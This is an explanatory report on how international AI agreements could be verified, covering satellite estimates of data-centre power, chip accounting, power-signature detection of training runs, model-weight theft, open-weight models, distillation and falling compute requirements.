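The Federation of American Scientists compared satellite images of a data centre site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with the developer's announcements. In October 2024 the developer, Khazna, announced that it had broken ground on the 100 MW data centre. A free satellite image from the day before supported the claim, showing disturbed earth inside a marked-out site. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna had first promised to start operating by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase.

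The second case was the original Colossus data centre, also in Memphis, which xAI built before it became part of SpaceX. The local utility had published the capacity of two substations, one of 8 MW and one of 150 MW. A third looked about as large as the 150 MW one, so the analyst estimated its capacity at about 150 MW too, which matched the utility's plans for the site. Estimates based on the cooling equipment were much rougher, ranging from 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

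Memphis also provides a small example of outsiders enforcing a limit. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but in April 2025 photographs from a chartered aircraft showed 35. After the public complained, xAI began removing the extra ones. By October, the authorities had permanently approved 15 turbines, and a satellite image showed 12. Gas turbines are large, stand outdoors and are easy to recognise, so anyone with a photograph could check their number against the permit.

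In both cases the analyst already knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that anyone can reliably find even very large data centres without that knowledge, because the buildings may look too ordinary. Cold War analysts had the same difficulty with hidden missile bases.

### From cooling fans to computing power

Epoch AI finds most of its sites through company announcements, news reports and earlier research. It then measures them from satellite images, checking the results against permits where it can. Its main formula is

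IT power = (capacity of one cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to the computers. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Researchers estimate each cooling unit's capacity from its type, its floor area and the number and width of its fans. They have compared these features with the specifications of hundreds of products.

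At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI's analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide. Their model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, but estimates can be badly wrong if analysts misidentify the equipment. They once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which was implausible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

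Power is only an indirect measure of computing. In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study computing infrastructure, argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they thought it was hard to tell from the images how many chips there were, what type they were or how much power they used. The federation accepts that the images can't show chips inside a building, but argues that they can be used to check construction and roughly estimate capacity.

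*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) is a study of a campus that Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, is building at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. The campus has nearly identical three-storey buildings in three zones, but those in the north zone have few or no cooling towers. This suggests that they do not hold powerful AI chips, since AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power as the industry average for the same space. Four buildings elsewhere on the campus have dense cooling, enough for 286 MW of computers.

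Satellite images also showed that some of these buildings were operating. One image showed water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, coloured "ghosts" around some fans were a sign that they were turning. By August 2026 three of the four buildings were running.

To estimate the site's chips from its power, Cottier and Bye needed information that satellites can't provide. They estimated which chips Huawei had installed from its sales over time, assuming that each chip went into service four months after its sale. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a page that dates each stage of construction, also applies a reported rack occupancy rate of about 76% for the area, because a half-empty hall can have the same cooling equipment on its roof as a full one. The resulting estimate was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 36,000 and 141,000.

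Heim and Pilz's doubts about chips therefore still hold, although analysts can now estimate power capacity fairly well. With an estimate that may be off by a factor of two, analysts could establish that Horinger is well above a limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents, but not whether it exceeds a limit of 90,000. As they did with missiles, treaty drafters could limit something outsiders can count, such as megawatts of cooling. But a megawatt supports about 1,200 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 and fewer than 500 at Horinger, so a limit on power would be stricter for the country with the less efficient chips.

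When it launched in November 2025, Epoch AI's map covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing power. By 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated the map's coverage at 46%, although the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 79%. The researchers deliberately started with the largest sites and mostly left out those that opened before 2024, so the missing sites are not necessarily hidden. China is a bigger gap. When the map had 86 sites, only three were Chinese, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources. Everlyn and colleagues track more than 1,000 data centres of all kinds in China, and note that published estimates of the country's total capacity differ by a factor of 15.

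### How small a data centre outsiders can find

An agreement that limited training would require inspectors to find undeclared data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how this task changes as the sites get smaller. They divide enforcement into three parts: keeping declared chips from breaking the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that someone has kept out of monitoring. They conclude that the third part fails first as the agreement forbids smaller amounts of computing.

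Outsiders can probably detect most AI data centres above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW of power, if the owner makes no effort to hide them. Detection becomes much less reliable below that size, mainly because the cooling equipment starts to look ordinary.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Usual cooling | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
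| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

Only about 3% of American commercial buildings have central chillers, but a few chillers on a medium-sized building do not look unusual. A row of tall cooling towers does look unusual beside a building of about 2,000 square metres, which can hold 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

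Electricity records are of limited help in identifying data centres. A data centre uses power at an almost constant rate day and night, unlike most offices. But at 10 MW its power use resembles that of a paper mill, a chemical plant or a cryptocurrency mine, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines. At 0.1 MW it resembles that of a very large number of ordinary businesses. An outsider also needs the electricity company's cooperation to see the records, but needs nobody's permission to use satellite images. The records and images are most useful together, because a building that looks normal may still use a suspicious amount of power.

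The 10 MW figure is less certain than it looks. It rests on one classifier, a program by Joshua Clymer that sorts satellite images into data centres and other buildings. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. The largest of those four used 3.2 MW, so the results are equally consistent with a limit of 4 MW or 9 MW. With only four small data centres in the sample, even a program that could find 30% of them would miss all four about a quarter of the time.

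Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also have an engineering reason to expect a change at about this size, because cooling towers are economical only above 5 to 10 MW. A program with a high success rate in a sample may still search a whole country poorly. If it wrongly flagged 1% of 100,000 large buildings, it would produce 1,000 false alarms.

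These limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten do not think outsiders could rule out a secret facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be hard to hide. They describe the uncertainty as large.

Whether 10 MW is good enough depends on the rule. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for agreements or ways to verify them. Four would forbid training runs above a limit, which ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The next table applies the speed from the first example to each possible limit.

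| Largest permitted run | H100s that could reach it in a year | Power for the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 80 | 0.08 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 800 | 0.8 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8,000 | 8 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | 80,000 | 80 MW |

Breaking the highest proposed limit on training compute would take either a large site or several years, but someone could break the lowest within a year using 80 chips, far too few for a satellite to notice. The proposal with the lowest limit would also monitor any group of chips equivalent to 16 or more H100s, so it depends almost entirely on controlling chips. Developers need less computing over time to reach a given capability, which is a reason to expect proposed limits to fall.

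### Looking for one building among thousands

Inspectors can visit suspicious buildings only if the list of them is short. In 2023 Pilz and Heim estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. They thought the first figure was probably too low.

Suppose one data centre on such a list is breaking an agreement and inspectors choose sites at random. 100 visits would have a 10% chance of finding it if the list had 1,000 sites, and about a 0.3% chance if it had 30,000. With 18 visits, the yearly limit under New START, the chances would fall to 1.8% and 0.06%. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the site is on the list, and someone hiding a data centre might well call the building something else.

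Better evidence about where to inspect would help more than extra inspections, as in the test ban talks of the early 1960s. If other information reduced 30,000 candidate sites to 300, the chance of success with 100 visits would rise to 33%. Some of that information would probably have to come from people, as it did with the enrichment plant at Natanz. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest protecting whistleblowers who report secret data centres, but a small site needs few staff, so fewer people know about it.

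### Chips compared with plutonium

Advanced chips might have the same role in an AI agreement as plutonium and enriched uranium have in nuclear safeguards, because only a few companies control the main stages of making them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the smallest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make leading-edge high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies data to an AI processor fast enough to keep it busy.

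Koopmanschap and Barten expect that governments could track new chips from the factory to a monitored data centre, and could stop production if tracking failed. They think a secret factory for the most advanced chips is currently infeasible because the plant would be too large and complex. If all new chips came under control, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

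Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect, because a factory can count exactly how many it has shipped, whereas plutonium has to be measured. Chips are harder to track after they are sold, because they have many lawful uses and many owners, who can resell them. Nuclear inspectors deal mostly with a limited number of specialised plants, while AI chips are used by banks, hospitals, universities and film studios.

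Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million, of which 15.7 million can be linked to the companies that own them. Concentrated ownership makes this easier. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025. Knowing who owns the chips does not reveal which buildings they are in. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located facilities with only 15% of the stock when it launched its map, a figure that is now out of date.

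The data lists 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million chips under China, without naming the companies. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

Ten thousand H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in ten months. If we treat that many chips as the equivalent of one significant quantity of nuclear material, a million missing chips would be 100 significant quantities, compared with a measurement error of about ten at a reprocessing plant like Rokkasho. However, nobody has yet made the owners declare their chips. Inspectors at Rokkasho begin with the operator's own accounts, while Epoch AI works from sales figures and company reports, so declarations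 under a treaty could reduce the number of missing chips considerably.

Advanced AI chips may also have substitutes, unlike plutonium and enriched uranium. Koopmanschap and Barten limit their analysis to specialised AI chips and leave open whether someone could use gaming graphics cards to break an agreement. If so, inspectors would have to account for a product sold in shops.

### China's own production

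The companies that control the most advanced stages of chipmaking are in the United States or in places friendly to it. This has let the US government restrict what China can buy without any agreement with China. The restrictions have only partly worked. A teardown of the main AI chip that Huawei sold in 2025 found processor parts from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI reports that Huawei stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of foreign parts in 2024 and 2025, and that Chinese firms had acquired more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before American controls took effect in December 2024.

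Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips, equal in computing power to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equal to 23 million H100s. On these estimates, Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. High-bandwidth memory is the main bottleneck, and Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's production shows how much of it still depends on foreign supplies.

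| Memory in Huawei's 2026 AI chips | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| High-bandwidth memory smuggled later | 80,000 |

About a third of the chips appear to rely on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, though the exact mix is uncertain. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei might produce the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output that year. Processors are a less immediate limit than memory. SemiAnalysis has estimated that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could supply millions of them a month with no more than 20,000 silicon wafers, and put its advanced capacity for 2026 at 60,000 wafers a month. China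 still can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, so Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

Washington could also relax the controls. Arguing against sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, the Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million of them in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

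A share as small as 4% matters a good deal in commercial competition with Nvidia, but it does little to protect a treaty that limits training. The equivalent of 880,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in little more than three days, or equip 88 sites with 10,000 each. An agreement that tracked only chips from Taiwan and South Korea would miss all of these, so China would have to open its own factories to monitoring. Chinese production is also concentrated enough to have a chokepoint, since SMIC makes most of the country's advanced processors and CXMT makes most of its high-bandwidth memory.

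Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Outsiders can easily find a large chip factory, but they can't count its output from a satellite, and a visitor might learn manufacturing secrets worth far more than the count. The factory sensor that American negotiators proposed for the INF Treaty addressed a similar problem.

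## AI inference and model weights

Even a complete count of the world's AI chips would not show how they were being used. The same chip can train a model in the morning and run a finished one in the afternoon, with the same cooling in the same hall. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of how data centres affect electricity networks, describes the power needs of training and inference as comparable. A satellite image of turning fans shows that a site is busy, but not whether its chips are being used to train a model in breach of a limit or to answer customers' questions. Enrichment plants are just as ambiguous from outside, and inspectors learn more by taking samples there. Measurements inside a data centre can also help.

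### How the two workloads differ inside the building

A large training run usually uses many copies of a model at once. Each copy processes different data and calculates how the weights should change, and the copies must combine their results before any of them can continue. If a model has a trillion weights and each change takes 16 bits, every copy must share about two terabytes at each update. Copies that serve customers do not need to exchange anything, because one user's conversation does not affect another's.

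Training also needs more memory than inference. It commonly takes about 16 bytes per weight, because the chips must store the corrections and a running record of earlier corrections. Inference can use one byte per weight or even half a byte, plus temporary storage for each conversation.

Models read and write text in tokens, which are short pieces of words. During inference, the chips process the whole question in parallel, which keeps their processors busy. They then produce the answer one token at a time, reading the weights from memory again for each one. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the example of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights. At 4 bits each, the weights take up 500 GB, and a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips needs about 0.9 milliseconds to read them once. Reading the weights usually limits how fast the model answers, so operators serve hundreds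 of users together and use each read for all of them.

Training and inference also draw power differently. Training chips compute together, then wait while they exchange results. A large cluster's power draw can fall by 80–95% in a fraction of a second, according to *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for smoothing these swings. In inference, smaller groups of chips respond to requests that arrive at irregular times, so the swings in their power draw partly cancel out.

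Instruments can recognise these differences. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip while it ran 17 language models and 25 other programs. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not encountered before. The clearest sign of training was the weight update, a step that inference lacks. The method requires an inspector to have access to the chip's own power cables.

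A meter on a whole site's power supply would be less intrusive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that looks for training's rhythm of computing and waiting, which repeats about once a second. Inference has no such fixed rhythm. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data and wrongly flagged 1% of inference. Operators can try to disguise the rhythm, but at considerable cost.

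That error rate would produce about three false alarms a day at a site under constant observation, so inspectors would have to combine many readings before accusing anyone. The method detects a repeating cycle rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle would also trigger it. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre, so their results depend on how realistic the simulation was.

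### Reinforcement learning combines both workloads

In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers to a problem, a program scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Generating the answers is inference, although its purpose is training. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers generate these answers with the same software they use to serve customers. In its measurements, generating the answers took up 49–58% of the time.

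Inference can take a much larger share of the computing. Training one version of Olmo 3, an open model, took 20 servers to generate answers and eight to update the weights. The updating servers spent 75% of their time waiting, and *Olmo 3* (2025) estimates that inference used about five times as much computing as updating the weights. In another run it used about 14 times as much.

The servers that generate answers can be in a different building from the ones that update the weights. They receive a fresh copy of the weights from time to time and send back text. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that a model with 32 billion weights typically takes 15 to 20 minutes to generate one round of answers. At 16 bits per weight, a new copy of that model would cross a link of one gigabyte per second in about a minute. A company could therefore declare a site as an inference service while using it to produce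 training material for another site. The meter that Kimpson and colleagues propose would probably not flag the first site, because no weights would be changing there.

Anyone drafting a limit on training has to decide whether to count the computing used to generate artificial training data. In 2025, Epoch AI and policy writers from Google DeepMind pointed out that the European Union's AI Act counts it, while an American executive order that is no longer in force did not. Counting it closes a gap but makes the rule harder to check, because the same model output could go to a customer or into a training set, and an inspector would have to know which.

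### Better results from a finished model

Extra inference can also make a finished model more capable without changing its weights. The model can write out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, use tools such as a web search, or attempt a problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, and a 99.4% chance in 100, if the attempts are independent. Repeated attempts only help if someone can recognise a correct answer, so they are more useful for writing a computer program, which the user can test, than for writing a business plan.

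Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress on three of four measures. Since the first models trained to reason at length appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models without this training. Extra inference does not explain all of this difference. Developers also expanded reinforcement learning in the same few months as they began to use more inference.

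A limit on new training runs would therefore not freeze what AI can do, because a government that respected it could still get more out of its existing models by adding chips to run them. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that the capacity for agentic inference, which means running models that carry out long tasks with tools, had grown by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while the chips' computing power had grown by a factor of 2.6. Much of the gap is probably because agentic inference depends heavily on memory speed, which has been growing faster than computing power. A monitor who counted only computing power, measured in H100-equivalents, would have underestimated the growth in capacity by a factor of about 1.8.

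Limiting the total amount of inference would restrict ordinary business. Each weight a model uses takes one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model that uses 100 billion weights at a time needs 2 × 10^11 operations per token. A limit of 10^26 operations, the size of the training run in the earlier example, would allow 500 trillion tokens. According to Epoch AI, Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. At that rate, one company's staff would reach the limit in about eight months. This comparison is rough because Meta's models may be smaller and chips can reuse some of their work on repeated text.

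### Spreading inference over many sites

Copies of a finished model can work independently, so their owner can put them in different buildings. Epoch AI estimates that one 72-chip rack running Kimi K2.6 could produce 400,000 tokens a second when answering fairly short requests. That is enough to serve about 11,000 people at once at 35 tokens a second each. The newest racks of this size draw 190 to 230 kilowatts, far less than the 10 MW below which satellite analysts begin to miss data centres.

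Long tasks need much more hardware. By the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold about 48,000 racks of the kinds Epoch AI studied. With 128,000 tokens of context per request, these racks could together produce about 500 million tokens a second, or roughly 10,000 per rack. At 35 tokens a second per agent, one rack could run about 300 agents, and a million agents would need about 3,400 racks with more than 240,000 chips.

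A state could therefore hide a few hundred agents in an office building, but hiding a million would be much harder. Whether a few hundred matter depends on what each can do. They could add little to a country's economic output, but they might be enough to find weaknesses in another country's power grid.

The chips are also spread among many owners. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. An agreement that covered only the leading developers would leave out most of the capacity that could run a copied model.

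### A model as a file

A model with a trillion weights at 8 bits each takes up one terabyte. The file fits on a pocket-sized drive and takes about 17 minutes to transfer at one gigabyte per second.

The model's weights would fit in the memory of 13 chips with 80 GB each, the usual amount on an H100. Inference also needs working memory, so in practice the model takes about 16 chips, which fit in two ordinary AI servers. They would draw about 20 kilowatts, less than the small centrifuge hall that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. The same chips would need almost 500 years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but anyone who obtains the weights can skip training.

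| | Amount that matters | Can a thief copy it? | What the holder still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | No | The rest of the bomb |
| Pathogen | One vial | Yes, by growing it | A laboratory and a way to spread it |
| Cyber weapon | Half a megabyte, for Stuxnet | Yes, perfectly | A target with an unrepaired flaw |
| Model weights | One terabyte | Yes, perfectly | About 16 chips |

A thief who copies an AI model leaves the original in place, so an inspector who checked every declared file would find nothing missing. Stealing plutonium, by contrast, leaves a shortage that inspectors may notice in the accounts. A government also could not prove that it had deleted its last copy of a model, and the same is true of cyber weapons.

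Stolen weights can also stay useful for longer than a stolen cyber weapon. When tools were stolen from the National Security Agency, Microsoft could repair the flaw they exploited, but no repair can disable a model on someone else's computers. The model loses its value only as better ones become available. But to run the model, the thief needs specialised chips, which are much harder to make or copy than the file.

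The size of the file gives some protection, because a company can limit how much data leaves its data centre. The file is about two million times as large as Stuxnet. At roughly four bytes per token, a rack that produces 400,000 tokens a second sends out only 1.6 megabytes a second. A thief who disguised the weights as 1% of that flow would need about two years to extract them. With 1,000 racks this would take 17 hours, so serving more customers makes a theft easier to hide. Limits on network traffic would not stop an employee who copied the weights onto a drive.

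### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are models whose developers publish the weights. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) compares these models with telephone equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress set up a $5 billion programme to replace. Officials could find a radio on a mast, but a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

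A company's use of Chinese AI models can leave little trace. Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has used 25 families of Chinese models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so spending records would reveal little about this use. The congressional committees obtained much of their information by asking the companies for documents and briefings.

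A developer that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw them and loses control of the model's safeguards. Training can make a model refuse dangerous requests, but the committees warn that others can remove such safeguards from an open-weight model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

Keeping a model private may delay the spread of its capabilities by only a few months. The committees cite an American developer's September 2026 finding that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which its developer had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the best open-weight models 6–7 months behind the best closed ones in cyber abilities. A country that restricted only its own developers would probably see a comparable model appear elsewhere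 within a year.

The committees argued against dependence on China but did not object to open weights as such. Their recommendations begin with building an American alternative.

### Copying abilities through a model's answers

Distillation lets a developer copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. The developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". If one company owns both, the student can learn from the probability that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. The early example DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer weights, and took 3% as much computing to train. An outsider usually gets only the finished text, which is less informative but can still contain thousands of worked solutions.

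On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models, on an industrial scale, since at least late 2024. The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) alleges that the Chinese government probably knew about the extraction, and that the companies sent requests through several cloud providers and through resellers known as "transfer stations".

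Billions of tokens are a small amount by industry standards. A billion tokens is about 4 GB of text, which the rack in the earlier example could produce in 42 minutes. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the world's total traffic is about 5 billion tokens a second. A distillation request can also look exactly like one from a student or a programmer, so distillation is not very observable or distinctive.

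The agencies advised American companies to look for unusual patterns of use, share what they find and subtly alter the answers they give suspicious accounts. Altering answers carries the same risk of false alarms as other kinds of monitoring, and an honest customer who uses the service heavily could receive worse answers without knowing it.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. It described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The article adds that the agencies published no evidence. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique but object to its scale, its secrecy and the breach of the American companies' terms of use. So the two governments disagree about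 both what happened and which rule it would have broken.

Distillation gives a rival less than stealing the weights does, because the rival still has to train its own model and needs enough chips to do so. But a company can't prevent distillation just by guarding its weights, because the copying happens through the service it sells.

### What an agreement could cover

Governments could agree on security standards for storing weights. Each already has good reason to protect its own models, so a shared standard would require little that it did not already want to do. Checking compliance is harder, because an inspector who learned how a rival guarded its weights would also learn how to steal them. A promise not to steal weights would avoid such inspections. But it would be a rule on conduct, like the 2015 promise between the United States and China not to steal trade secrets, and enforcing it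 would depend on identifying the thief.

Publishing a model is much easier to observe. Developers usually announce their models under their own names, and anyone can download the file. An agreement could require certain safety tests before publication, and outsiders could then check that the published file is the one that was tested by comparing the digital fingerprints of the two. If a dangerous model were released in violation of the agreement, a state could respond but could not recall the copies. A rule on publication also would not stop a government from quietly giving a model to its own army or an ally.

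Neither China nor the United States seems eager to restrict publication now. According to the House committees, China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The committees' chairs want the United States to compete with its own open-weight models.

An agreement could instead control the hardware that runs the weights. Chips can be counted, and large-scale use needs many of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) limits its proposals to the use of thousands of chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm what operators declare about this use, account for what known chips do the rest of the time, and rule out hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips. They might do part of this with devices that report what the chips are doing.

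Such an agreement could limit how widely a state or company uses a model, but a small group running a stolen copy would operate far below the scale it covers. Even the 16-H100 limit in the strictest proposal Koopmanschap and Barten examined would only just cover a model with a trillion weights at 8 bits each, and the same model at 4 bits would fit on eight H100s.

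## The falling amount of computing a given capability needs

Training a leading model takes hundreds of times as many chips as running one copy of it, so training is easier to monitor. That advantage shrinks over time because researchers keep finding better model designs, better training text and better ways to adjust the weights, and each improvement lets a developer reach the same result with fewer operations. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress and measure it by how much the computing needed for a fixed level of capability falls in a year.

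Meanwhile, the largest training runs have grown. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the computing used for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, was growing by a factor of four to five a year. Later stages, called post-training, teach the model to reason and follow instructions. Spending has grown at a similar rate. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You reports that Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But that money also pays for experiments and for serving customers, so it does not show how large any single run was.

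Suppose that the largest run is 10^26 FLOP today and grows 4.5 times a year, while the computing needed for a fixed capability falls to a third each year. After three years the largest run would be about 9 × 10^27 FLOP and would need a much bigger site, which would make it easier to detect. But a developer who wanted only the capability of today's largest run could get it with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would be easier to do in secret. A treaty could freeze the size of training runs, but the computing needed for a given capability could keep falling.

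### Three estimates of the rate

The standard historical estimate is that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year, halving roughly every eight months. Anson Ho and colleagues published it in 2024, after comparing how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text with how much computing had gone into them. The estimate covers only pretraining, and most of its data is older than today's reasoning models.

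A newer estimate, from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, is about six times a year. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, soon become too easy, which makes it hard to compare models from different years. The researchers therefore put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With every model on the same scale, the researchers could compare how much computing earlier and later models had needed for the same capability. The method reduces a model's abilities to a single number, although some models are better at programming and others at reading images.

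The highest estimate, 16 to 60 times a year, comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a Californian organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. Its analysis covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less computing than any before them, to show how fast the requirement fell. The median line gives 16 times a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement gives about 60. The author expected about 20 times for the following year, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2 and 200.

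A few inefficient models could account for much of this. The first company to reach a new level is usually trying to get there quickly, not to save computing. Suppose it uses 10^25 FLOP when a careful developer could have used 3 × 10^24, and a year later another company needs only 5 × 10^23. The line would show a 20-fold fall, but methods would have improved only sixfold. With two years of data and few models at each level, one wasteful model at the start of a line can make it much steeper.

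Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, can also make the fall in computing look faster than it is. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, which MIRI used, leave out the computing used to generate artificial training data. For phi-4, a small model whose developers used GPT-4o to write much of its training text, that computing was about a quarter of the pretraining budget.

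That is a good reason to doubt the estimate of 60 times a year as a measure of scientific progress, but a weaker reason to ignore it in a treaty, because a cheat could use distillation too. A state trying to reproduce an existing capability may be able to learn from published methods and a working model, neither of which the original developer had. If the leading models and methods stayed secret, the lower estimates would be a better guide.

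### From 10,000 chips to six servers

In the earlier example, 10,000 H100s took 290 days to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. If the computing needed falls by a factor of r each year, the number of chips that could reach the same capability in the same time after t years is

N = 10,000 / r^t

| Years from now | r = 3 | r = 6 | r = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3,300 | 1,700 | 500 |
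| 2 | 1,100 | 280 | 25 |
| 3 | 370 | 46 | 1 or 2 |

Outsiders can probably find most undisguised sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, so this run starts at that limit and immediately falls below it. After three years at the historical rate, the chips would draw about 0.4 MW, and air conditioners like those on many commercial buildings could cool them. If the computing needed fell sixfold each year instead, the run would need only 46 chips after three years, which would fit in six ordinary servers.

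A larger training run stays visible for longer, but not by much. Suppose a capability needs 100,000 H100s for 290 days today. If the computing it needs falls by a factor of 3 each year, it would reach the 10,000-chip limit in 2.1 years. At a factor of 6 it would take 1.3 years, and at 20, nine months. Starting with a million chips, ten times as many, would only double these times. Enrichment has also become more efficient. Centrifuges need about a fiftieth of the electricity that diffusion did, but they took decades to spread through the industry. At the historical rate, the computing needed for training would fall by as much in three and a half years.

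These figures assume that the trend continues, which it may not. They also leave out improvements in hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that newer chips fit the same amount of computing into a smaller site, so the site needed for a given capability could shrink even if algorithms stopped improving.

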